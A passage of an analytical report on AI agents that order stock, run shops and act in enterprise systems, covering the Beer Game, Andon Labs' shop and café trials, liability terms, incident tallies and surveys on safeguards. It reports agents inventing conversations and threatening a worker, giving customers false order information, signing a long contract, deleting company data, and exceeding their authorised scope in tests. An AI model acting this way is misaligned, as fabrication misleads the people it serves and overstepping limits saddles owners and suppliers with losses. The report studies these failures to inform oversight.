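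A rough calculation suggests that the agents would have done worse than the fixed-level rule, under which each firm orders what its customer has just ordered. Suppose every firm starts with 12 cases in stock, as in Jiang and colleagues' version, and receives four a week. When demand rises to eight, each firm sells four more cases a week than it receives until the larger deliveries arrive three weeks later, which uses up exactly 12 cases. No firm runs short, no order exceeds eight cases, and the four firms together pay less than 200 over 25 weeks.

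If orders take two weeks to reach the supplier, the firms do run short and the total rises to about 550. Both figures are well below the trained agents' average of 952. The starting stock in this example happens to suit the jump in demand. If demand had risen to 16, somebody would have had to raise the fixed level. Still, this simple rule would have been much harder to beat than the students were, and it would have given the same result in all 30 runs.

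Jiang and colleagues ran a formula that adjusts each firm's target to recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They count this against the formula because they wanted a simulation that reproduces human mistakes. For a company that wants steady orders, however, the result is a reason to use the formula.

Agents may be more useful alongside formulas. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes tests of Gemini 3 Flash on 1,320 inventory problems. The model scored 0.494 when it made every decision itself. When it received a formula's recommendation and could overrule it, the score rose to 0.538. When the model only estimated quantities such as future demand and the formula placed the order, the score was 0.501, too close to 0.494 to be a clear improvement. The ability to overrule the formula seems valuable on average, for example when the model can account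 for a holiday that the formula doesn't include. But it also allows the model's inconsistency to affect the orders, and an average score doesn't show how bad the worst orders were.

A model can also write the ordering rule instead of placing the orders. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced a rule that estimates how much usable stock will remain just before the next delivery and adjusts that estimate for uncertainty. It then orders the difference between the adjusted estimate and a target, up to a physical limit. Without the adjustment, it is a rule researchers already knew.

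Ordinary software can then apply the rule every week. Given the same stock and forecast, it always places the same order, so the decision-driven part of the variance disappears. People can also test the rule on past sales before using it. But a fixed rule can't respond to anything its author left out, such as news that a supplier's factory has burned down.

### From four simulated firms to real ones

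The Beer Game has one product, one supplier for each firm and an unlimited supply of raw materials. Real buyers can split an order between suppliers, cancel it, or call to ask why a delivery is late, and any of these could stop a disturbance early. A real supplier may also question an order ten times the usual size, which the simulated supplier accepts. But real suppliers serve many customers, so one agent's mistake could affect firms outside its own chain.

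In the main experiments, a language model ran every firm, but a company that adopts an ordering agent today will mostly trade with people and conventional software. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a Beer Game closer to this situation, in which one agent shares the supply chain with three firms that follow fixed formulas. Such firms add no random errors, but they can still amplify the agent's errors.

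The cost figures will soon be out of date. GPT-5 mini's costs were 70% lower than its predecessor's, and a current model may well do better than any in the tables. But a better model will not change the delays or give each firm a fuller view of the others. Any inconsistency that remains in the model's orders will still grow as they pass up the chain to the factory.

A company can measure this inconsistency before it lets an agent place real orders. It can simulate its own stock, give the agent last year's sales week by week, repeat the year 30 times, and look at the most expensive run as well as the average. Running its existing ordering formula through the same year would show whether the agent does better.

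## Agents that buy, stock and route real goods

An order in the Beer Game changes only a simulated stock figure, but when an agent orders goods for a real company, a supplier packs them, a carrier reserves truck space, and the buyer owes money to both. The decisions companies might hand over to agents are mostly about replenishment (when to reorder and how much), production schedules, the choice of carrier, and rerouting shipments in transit.

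### Recommending and executing

An agent can recommend any of these decisions or carry it out. If it recommends ordering 400 cartons when 40 are needed, a planner can correct the number, but if it places the order itself, the mistake goes straight to the supplier. The law firm Foley & Lardner writes on Mondaq that older tools made recommendations, while the newest ones place purchase orders, adjust reserve stock, choose carriers and reroute shipments with little or no human approval.

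The firm writes that Walmart uses agents for autonomous restocking and rerouting across its fulfilment network, and that agents at Flexport, which arranges transport for other companies' goods, autonomously manage about 40% of its freight forwarding operations. The article cites no source for either claim and doesn't define the 40%, which could be a share of shipments, decisions, or routine tasks such as sending status updates. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much authority the agents have, since an agent that picks the ship for 40% of the containers has far more power than one that writes 40% of the status updates.

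In interviews with TechTarget, companies described more modest uses. The chemicals maker Hexion plans a system that will use news and market reports to speed up purchasing decisions. Essentia, a mattress manufacturer, feeds every sale and change in freight costs into its purchasing projections, and its founder says this has stopped the company from overbuying raw materials. Both systems seem closer to recommending purchases than to making them.

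Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical devices and biological samples, has a chatbot that answers questions from the staff who coordinate shipments. The first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones, so the company rebuilt it to use only verified, current documents. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to act on it before a shipment goes astray.

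Mercury's chief executive, Josh Medow, doesn't expect to let AI handle situations with many parties any time soon. If a flight from Boston to London is late, someone may have to find another carrier, discuss the options with the customer, update the customs broker and warn the recipient. Doing half of these tasks can be worse than doing none. An agent that rebooks the flight but doesn't send the broker new paperwork could leave the samples warming up at the airport.

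Suppliers of supply chain software disagree about how much agents can do on their own. David Vallejo of SAP told TechTarget that customers still want to approve decisions that involve several companies, but can let many smaller decisions run without human approval. He thinks the technology is probably more mature than customers' trust in it. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder is more cautious. He says software can reliably automate structured jobs such as loading and routing trucks, but agents struggle when conditions change.

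Burchett's point complicates the main argument for autonomous rerouting, which is speed in a crisis. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that agents could detect a disruption, compare the options and respond within minutes instead of days. Metzger works for SAP. A fast response is most valuable during a disruption, when conditions also differ most from those the agent normally handles.

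### The shop in Anthropic's office

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has published far more detail than these companies about what happens when an agent handles money and stock. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment.

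The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It chose the products, looked for suppliers, set prices, decided when to restock, and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, posed as the wholesaler. The customers were real, but the agent's email tool could not reach outside firms, so its mistakes could not commit those firms to anything.

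The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others did the same. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking costs. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and ignored a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

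Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. An invented conversation could cost a larger business more than an underpriced cube, because a buyer who thinks a delivery is already arranged won't order one.

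Ordinary software could prevent several of these errors. A checkout can block sales below cost and display a payment account that the agent cannot change. To guard against invented deliveries, the stock system could list goods as "on order" only after the supplier sends a confirmation number.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The report also describes agents giving customers false information about their orders, sometimes because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window or because the agent hadn't used a tool to check.

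One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, but the cash loss was probably much smaller, because the credit was only a promise of future goods and the agent cancelled orders from the same promotion after asking Andon Labs for advice. An outside company holding $49,000 of credit might not have let the shop cancel it.

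### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks in which the agent lost money had largely disappeared. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had added shops in New York and London. It could always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase.

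One of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a good reason not to rely on one agent to approve another's purchase orders.

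The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and the employees who were the shop's customers grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The second phase is reasonable evidence that an agent can run a small shop at a profit in most weeks if a person checks the purchases, but it doesn't show what the same agent would do with a company card and no such checks.

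### Two later trials with outside suppliers

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents money to spend with real firms. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Less than two weeks after the shop opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported large, unnecessary orders.

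The shop was down $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. Rent for four months comes to $30,000, so if it came out of Luna's account, nearly half the loss was a cost the founders had fixed in advance.

The other trial is a café in Stockholm that opened in April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Early figures from the Associated Press, relayed by Futurism, show that the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Much of the spending went on start-up costs. But according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona also bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins,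 on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Some of the bad orders had the same cause as the loss of Yue's instruction. Futurism reports that Mona lost track of past orders once they dropped out of its context window, and that it ordered too much bread on some days and too little on others. The software could check an ordinary database of open orders before sending a new one, and that record would not depend on what is still in the model's context window.

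*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) reported that customers made fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's takings.

| Trial | Model | Who could spend money | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | Lost money |
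| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | A person, at the agent's request | Few loss-making weeks |
| Andon Market | Claude | The agent, with $100,000 | Down $62,000 after about four months |
| Andon Café | Gemini, later an OpenAI model | The agent, with about $21,000 | Still unprofitable in November 2026 |

The losses alone are poor evidence against the agents, because many new cafés and boutiques lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs did not run a comparison café with a human manager. The individual mistakes are more informative, such as the egg order, which a person who had stood in the café's kitchen would not have placed.

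### Orders that bind other firms

An agent can delete its own draft, but it needs the supplier's agreement to undo an order. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when trying to cancel or change an order. Someone at the supplier had to read them and may already have packed the goods. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in the experiment, and argues that a person should check any outgoing action that affects others.

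A contract can outlast the agent that signed it. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona, the AI agent running a Stockholm café, agreed to a three-year electricity contract with the supplier Vattenfall without comparing prices. Mona chose Vattenfall because it didn't require BankID, the Swedish digital identity system, which the agent couldn't use. Identity checks help a company confirm that an authorised person is signing, but they don't stop an agent from signing with a company that doesn't use them. An owner who wants to keep an agent from signing long contracts therefore can't rely on other companies' checks.

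A spending limit can also fail to prevent a bad commitment. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee asked to lock in a January price for onions. The agent acting as chief executive proposed a contract for 400 lb at $0.65 per pound. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the contract price and the January price. If onions cost $0.90 in January, the shop would owe $100. If they cost $0.50, the employee would owe $60. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

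A $500 limit would not have stopped this contract, so an owner also needs to restrict the kinds of agreement an agent can make. For example, the software could allow purchases for delivery within 60 days but send leases, price guarantees, subscriptions and job offers to a person for review. Andon Labs had a person check some emails in this way. When an agent running a vending machine tried to ask MIT about licensing algorithms, the reviewer stopped the message. A large company couldn't read every email its agents write, but it could review the first message to a new supplier and any new type of contract.

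Gieger and Metzger also warn that companies with similar data and ordering logic could all turn to the same suppliers, transport or stock. Suppose a factory in Taiwan closes and fifty companies' agents find the same replacement in South Korea within minutes. The first few get the parts, and the others wait or pay more. This could happen even without an agent bullwhip, since perfectly consistent agents would make the same choice.

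### When the records differ from the goods

An ordering agent usually relies on stock counts in a database, which may be wrong, while a warehouse worker can see that a shelf is empty. TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn't run your supply chain* argues that companies need continuous sensing of where goods are and what condition they are in before agents can safely run operations. Its author works for Wiliot, which makes sensor tags for goods, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but inaccurate stock records are a real problem.

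Suppose the record shows 12 bottles of a drink, but someone has taken eight without paying, so the shelf holds four. The agent reorders when the record falls to five. After four more sales, the shelf is empty and the record shows eight. No more bottles can be sold, so the record stays at eight and the agent never reorders. Conventional ordering software can make the same mistake. An agent with wider reach can make it worse, for instance by concluding that the drink has stopped selling and dropping it from the range.

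Something similar seems to have happened at the café. During the summer, Mona saw that the staff were throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering all fresh food, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The only food left was a chocolate ball sealed in plastic. Waste fell, but a barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Because sales records don't include customers who leave without buying, the decision would have looked like a success from the records alone.

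The baristas knew what the records left out, but they often learned of Mona's plans only when a delivery arrived, according to Dnes.bg's *3000 ръкавици, 120 яйца, 22 кг домати* (2026). Showing them each order before it went out would have taken a few minutes a day and would probably have prevented the egg order.

A mistake in a production schedule can go unnoticed for longer. For example, a plant might bottle juice and lemonade on the same line and have to stop for cleaning whenever it switches. An agent told to reduce stoppages schedules four weeks of juice. The plant sells 100 pallets of lemonade a week and has 350 in the warehouse. For three weeks the line never stops, every customer gets their order on time, and the weekly figures improve. In the fourth week the plant is 50 pallets of lemonade short.

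A manager who looks only at output and deliveries would notice the problem in week four, when there is not enough time left to make the lemonade. Software that projects each product's stock forward could have rejected the schedule on the first day. Software could check staff schedules too. At Andon Market, Luna approved every request for time off, including late ones that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. A rule requiring at least one person on each shift would have blocked those approvals.

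### Air freight for a shipment that was on time

In one of Foley & Lardner's hypothetical scenarios, an agent mistakes a delay in the data for a delay in the shipment and pays for air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. The times and prices below are illustrative.

A factory needs a load of parts by Friday morning. At 6 pm on Tuesday the truck passes a depot two days from the factory, so it should arrive at 6 pm on Thursday. Then the carrier's data feed stops updating, though the truck keeps moving. When the agent checks the shipment at 6 pm on Wednesday, the latest record still places the truck at the depot, so the agent adds two days and predicts arrival at 6 pm on Friday.

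If the parts are late, the factory loses a day's production, worth $40,000. Flying in a second batch costs $18,000 in freight. Paying for the flight makes sense if the chance that the truck is late exceeds 18,000 ÷ 40,000, or 45%. The agent treats the delay as nearly certain, so it orders the second batch and books the flight. The truck arrives on schedule on Thursday evening, and the second batch lands a few hours later.

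The agent's calculation was sound, but it treated a location from 24 hours earlier as the current one. Ordinary software could check the age of the record and not count an old one as evidence of a delay. It could also check the carrier's other trucks. If all 30 appear to have stopped at the same minute, the fault is almost certainly in the feed.

Without such a check, one fault in the feed could trigger many bookings before anyone called the carrier. Ten like this one would cost $180,000. An approval prompt for purchases above $10,000 would help only if it showed the age of the record. A planner who saw only "truck two days away, line stops Friday" would probably approve the flight too.

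### Why the buyer usually pays

The factory owes the airline for flying the parts and the supplier for providing them, and it has to store parts that it won't need for weeks. It has no claim against the trucking company, which delivered on time. The only party left to claim against is the agent's vendor, but Foley & Lardner writes that standard contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid, often a year's subscription. Many of the losses an agent is most likely to cause may also fall under a waiver of consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a fault, such as lost production.

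The waiver excludes certain kinds of loss, and the cap limits the total the vendor owes. Suppose the factory pays $24,000 a year for the agent and the cap equals that fee. If the waiver covers urgent freight, the factory may recover nothing for a single $18,000 flight, even though that is below the cap. Ten such flights would cost $180,000. Even if a court decided that the waiver didn't apply, the vendor would owe no more than $24,000, and the factory would bear the other $156,000.

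The factory would also have to show who caused the loss. The vendor could blame the carrier's feed, the factory's own IT staff for connecting it badly, or its managers for letting the agent spend $18,000 without approval. Foley & Lardner therefore recommends contracts that give the buyer access to the agent's decision logs. Those logs should include the data the agent received, because the carrier's system may show the correct location today even if the agent received a wrong one on Wednesday.

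Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that charges $24,000 a year can't insure every customer's production line at that price, and it doesn't control how much each customer allows the agent to spend. But a buyer who accepts the cap should limit the agent's authority accordingly. A factory can estimate its possible loss if the agent can commit only $5,000 a day without approval, but not if the agent has an open account at an airline. Foley & Lardner recommends such limits on value, quantity and route changes, along with manual overrides and liability caps that reflect the agent's autonomy. The firm sells advice on these contracts and cites no survey of how common the standard terms are, so its use of "typically" rests on its own experience.

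Making an agent too reluctant to spend also has costs. Brad Forester of JBF Consulting, which advises manufacturers on supply chains, told TechTarget that missed shipments can lead to penalties. If the truck really had broken down, blocking the booking would have saved the factory $18,000 but cost it $40,000.

### Why failures at ordinary companies are hard to count

There is little public evidence on agents' ordering mistakes, and most of it comes from experiments. Foley & Lardner's four scenarios are hypothetical, and the executives in TechTarget's article describe no case in which an agent placed a bad order. Andon Labs publishes its agents' mistakes because it runs its shops to find them. A manufacturer doesn't have that reason to publish and may not want its customers or suppliers to know about such mistakes.

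A company may not even recognise that an agent has failed. An unnecessary air freight bill looks the same in the accounts whether a planner or an agent booked the flight, and excess stock could equally come from a poor forecast. The deletion at PocketOS became public because customers were standing at rental counters and the founder wrote about it. A factory can pay for the same parts twice without any customer noticing.

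The small number of published failures is therefore weak evidence that these agents are safe, and equally weak evidence of hidden losses, because companies may give their agents little authority or planners may catch the mistakes. Andon Labs' results don't resolve this either. Customers at its vending machines tried to trick the agents, often several times a day, which an agent ordering cardboard boxes would rarely face. But its staff regularly rescued the agents, so the published losses may understate what an unsupervised agent would have lost.

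A company could learn much more from its own records by marking every order that an agent placed without approval. It could then count how many of those orders it later cancelled, changed or regretted, and compare the cost with that of orders its human planners placed over the same months.

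## Whether safeguards are keeping pace with deployment

To judge whether safeguards are keeping up, it helps to separate the number of incidents, the rate per action, and the harm each incident does. A company that runs four times as many AI agents may have more incidents even though each agent makes fewer mistakes, so a rising count doesn't prove that agents have become more dangerous.

### Expected harm as a product of four numbers

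Expected harm is the average loss a company should plan for over a period such as a year. A simple formula is

expected harm = actions × error rate × share not caught × cost

Actions are tool calls, and the error rate is the share of them that would do damage if nothing stopped them. The share not caught is the fraction of these errors that get past enforced limits, people and automated checks, and the cost is the average loss from each error that does.

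Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls in a year and one in 10,000 is a damaging error. The next year they make four times as many calls with a model that errs half as often, so the number of damaging errors doubles from 100 to 200.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 200 |
| Share not caught | 50% | 50% |
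| Incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Average cost | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The model's developer could truthfully advertise half as many errors per action even though incidents had doubled. The average harm per incident has not changed, so the total harm has doubled too. To bring the total back to $100,000, the company would have to catch three-quarters of the errors instead of half, or halve the average cost per incident, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

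The table holds everything else equal, but in real companies other things usually change too. An owner whose agent has made no mistakes for months may read fewer of its prompts and give it access to more systems. The error rate then falls while the share of errors not caught and their cost rise. An average also hides rare disasters. Losing $5 million once in 50 years has the same expected cost as losing $100,000 every year, but a small company might not survive the larger loss.

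### How fast the number of actions is growing

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

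The increase at large companies is too big to be sampling error, since the margin of error with 595 respondents is about four percentage points. But McKinsey let respondents judge what counted as scaling. It also measured the share of companies rather than the number of tool calls, so a company that went from ten agents to a thousand could count the same in both years.

Other evidence suggests that activity within companies is growing too. The software company that He and colleagues studied now produces about three times as many pull requests as before. Michael Chui of McKinsey writes that companies' token use has risen faster than the price per token has fallen. However, about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

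The share of large companies scaling agents grew by a factor of 1.48. If each of these companies also ran three times as many actions as a typical adopter did a year earlier, the total number of actions would be about 4.4 times as high. The factor of three is a guess based on one software company, but it illustrates how a modest rise in adoption could accompany the fourfold growth in the example.

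### What 7,246 incident reports contain

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, tried to count actual incidents. They collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's tracker, the security press and forum threads about failures in live systems. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand.

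Only 344 of the reports, fewer than 5%, described agents causing trouble for a company. In 188 of these cases there was no outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev classed 137 incidents as real damage:

| Kind of damage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Services or physical systems disrupted | 30 |
| Records or results silently corrupted | 23 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

The review shows what kinds of failure occur, but its totals are rough. Its three main categories (weak access controls, exposed data and real damage) add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188. It also lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. Some of these are probably versions of one widely repeated story, although three different systems could have produced the same bill.

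Some entries are also doubtful. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway reported recovering all of it. They count robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers, which is a different kind of failure from a language model misusing a software tool. They also include a customer-service chatbot whose records were publicly accessible, a fault that could have exposed the same data without any agent.

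### Why the number of reports jumped

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They attribute the increase to companies adopting coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. That explanation is plausible, but people may also have become more likely to report the failures they saw. If agents made 1,000 damaging mistakes in each of two years, and people published 2% of them in the first year and 8% in the second, reports would rise from 20 to 80 even though the agents made no more mistakes.

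Failures of coding agents are also unusually easy to report publicly. Several of Cyera's examples come from the GitHub page where users report problems with Claude Code. A manufacturer whose purchasing agent orders too many parts has no similar page for reporting the error. Counts based on public reports will therefore overstate the share of failures that involve coding agents.

The incident databases depend on public reports too. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and AI writes its summaries and explains its classifications. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes people using agents to attack companies. A count of entries about agents would combine these attacks with accidents like Yue's, even though the two call for different safeguards.

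Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial reason to count incidents generously and to call the trend alarming. Still, Halamish and Tokarev are probably right that many incidents never become public. A company may see no reason to announce a leaked password or an excessive permission that it fixed quickly, and may never notice one that did no visible damage.

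Public reports therefore show that these failures happen, and that agents deleted data in dozens of cases, but they can't provide an error rate because nobody has published how many actions the agents took in total. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of sampled tool calls were irreversible doesn't provide one either, since it counts actions that couldn't be undone, whether or not they were mistakes.

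### Four surveys with four definitions of trouble

Surveys avoid some of this bias because they also reach companies that never publish their failures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for a study commissioned by Token Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, 65% of organisations had at least one agent-related security incident in the previous year.

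A survey published in August by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) also arrived at 65%, but this was the share of organisations where an agent had acted outside its intended scope, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026). The 65% comprised 29% that had measurable harm and 36% that caught the problem in time.

Two surveys followed in October. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It seems to come from the security company Illumio, since Illumio's vice-president comments on the results. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey in which the security company Trellix asked 600 chief information security officers about insider risk, the danger from someone or something that already has legitimate access.

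| Survey | What it counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Security incident related to agents | 65% |
| EMA, with Cequence Security | Agent acting outside its intended scope | 65%, more than half of them near-misses |
| Apparently Illumio | AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% |
| Trellix | Insider risk from agents | 95% |

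Broader definitions produce higher figures. The two surveys with identical results also differ on harm. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, every affected organisation reported some material effect on its business, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. In EMA's survey, fewer than half of the affected organisations did. Financial loss is a more concrete measure, and 35% of the affected organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey reported it, or about 23% of all those surveyed.

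All four companies behind these surveys sell security products, so none had much reason to choose a narrow definition. The surveys also count a company with one incident the same as a company with 500. They are good evidence that trouble with agents is common in large organisations, but weak evidence of how much damage it does.

Better monitoring can make a company's record look worse. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, the communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers and found that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. Among those with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says that these companies see failures sooner. They may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw. Withdrawing a faulty agent shows that a safeguard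 worked, and a company that has never withdrawn one may have missed faults in its agents.

### How much companies catch, and how quickly

In the survey that Zorz describes, 70% of respondents said that AI could now decide and act on its own in matters that required a person's approval a year earlier. Human approval stopped few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so removing it doesn't necessarily mean that less gets caught. The effect depends on whether companies replace it with something better.

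Safeguards seem not to have kept pace with deployment in many cases. Of the same respondents, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Although 84% claimed to see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

EMA found an even wider gap between confidence and practice. Although 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents just the access required for the task. The specific answers are more believable than the general ones because giving them requires thinking about an actual procedure.

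Few companies automatically stop an agent's errors before they take effect. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey block the action automatically, 38% require human approval and 24% only require the action to be logged, which helps investigators afterwards but does not prevent the action.

Organisations usually take hours to discover an incident. Trellix's respondents needed an average of 15 hours to detect and respond to one. In EMA's survey, 32% of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security software, in which fewer than one in five organisations noticed the latest case of an agent exceeding its scope while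 it was happening.

A 15-hour response is too slow to prevent a deletion like PocketOS's, which took nine seconds, but it would leave ample time to undo the deletion within the 48 hours Railway now allows. A company that can't watch its agents more closely can still reduce the damage from their errors by delaying irreversible actions. This doesn't work for leaked data, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

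Old permissions add to the risk. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. EMA found that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and Cequence Security says that many of these left working credentials behind. Another agent might find those credentials, as the agent at PocketOS found Crane's token.

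Written policy doesn't close these gaps. Almost every IT leader in Delinea's survey said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI could access, yet 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems.

The survey that Zorz covers also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose defining exactly what an agent may do, which ranked last behind constraints built into the AI, containment from outside and human oversight. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks companies intend to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His company sells software for restricting connections between systems, but his point fits the cases at PocketOS and Amazon, where broad permissions stayed in place until something went wrong.

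Cyera proposes that a person confirm every irreversible action, and estimates that this would have prevented most of its 344 cases, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. The estimate holds only if people would have read the request, understood it and refused. Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of Git in Sky, suggests that the agent only gather data and prepare a plan, which a person would approve and a separate program would carry out. This is safer than confirmation alone because the agent never has permission to delete anything.

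None of these surveys can show directly whether controls are improving. McKinsey asked about agents in two successive years, so its figures show a trend. The surveys of controls were each run only once, with differently worded questions, so the 49% who can audit every action might be a great improvement on the year before. The best evidence that safeguards lag behind deployment is that most respondents admit to deploying first and adding safeguards later.

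### Small gains in reliability and fewer broken rules

Error rates are easier to measure in a laboratory. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. They attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the tools.

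One of their measures was consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task has a consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36.

Two agents with the same 80% success rate can be very different to work with. If one always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, its owner can learn which 20 not to give it. If the other succeeds four times out of five on every task, its owner has to check everything. The same problem appeared in the Beer Game, where identical conditions produced very different orders.

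Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months, although the models had become much better at the tasks. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The latest version of the study adds newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol, and its conclusion is the same.

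However, the overall score averages consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well an agent predicts its own failures. It leaves out rule violations, which are closest to the errors in the harm formula. The newest models did markedly better on these. In the customer-service tasks, they were less likely to change a booking without authorisation, skip an identity check or charge the wrong amount, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

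Rabanser and colleagues report violations separately because an average can obscure severe ones. Their safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, on a scale where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks and one that commits severe violations in 2% both have a risk of 0.02, though a company might tolerate only the minor violations.

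The customer-service test is also too small to detect rare errors. With five attempts at each of 26 tasks, a model that broke no rules in all 130 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 2%, or 20,000 violations in a million tasks. A language model judged the violations, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. The direction of the change is believable, but the results can't distinguish whether the newest models err once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100,000.

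### Agents that exceeded their authority in tests

A new model can still exceed its limits even when violations are fewer on average. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its flagship model, because the new version had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal.

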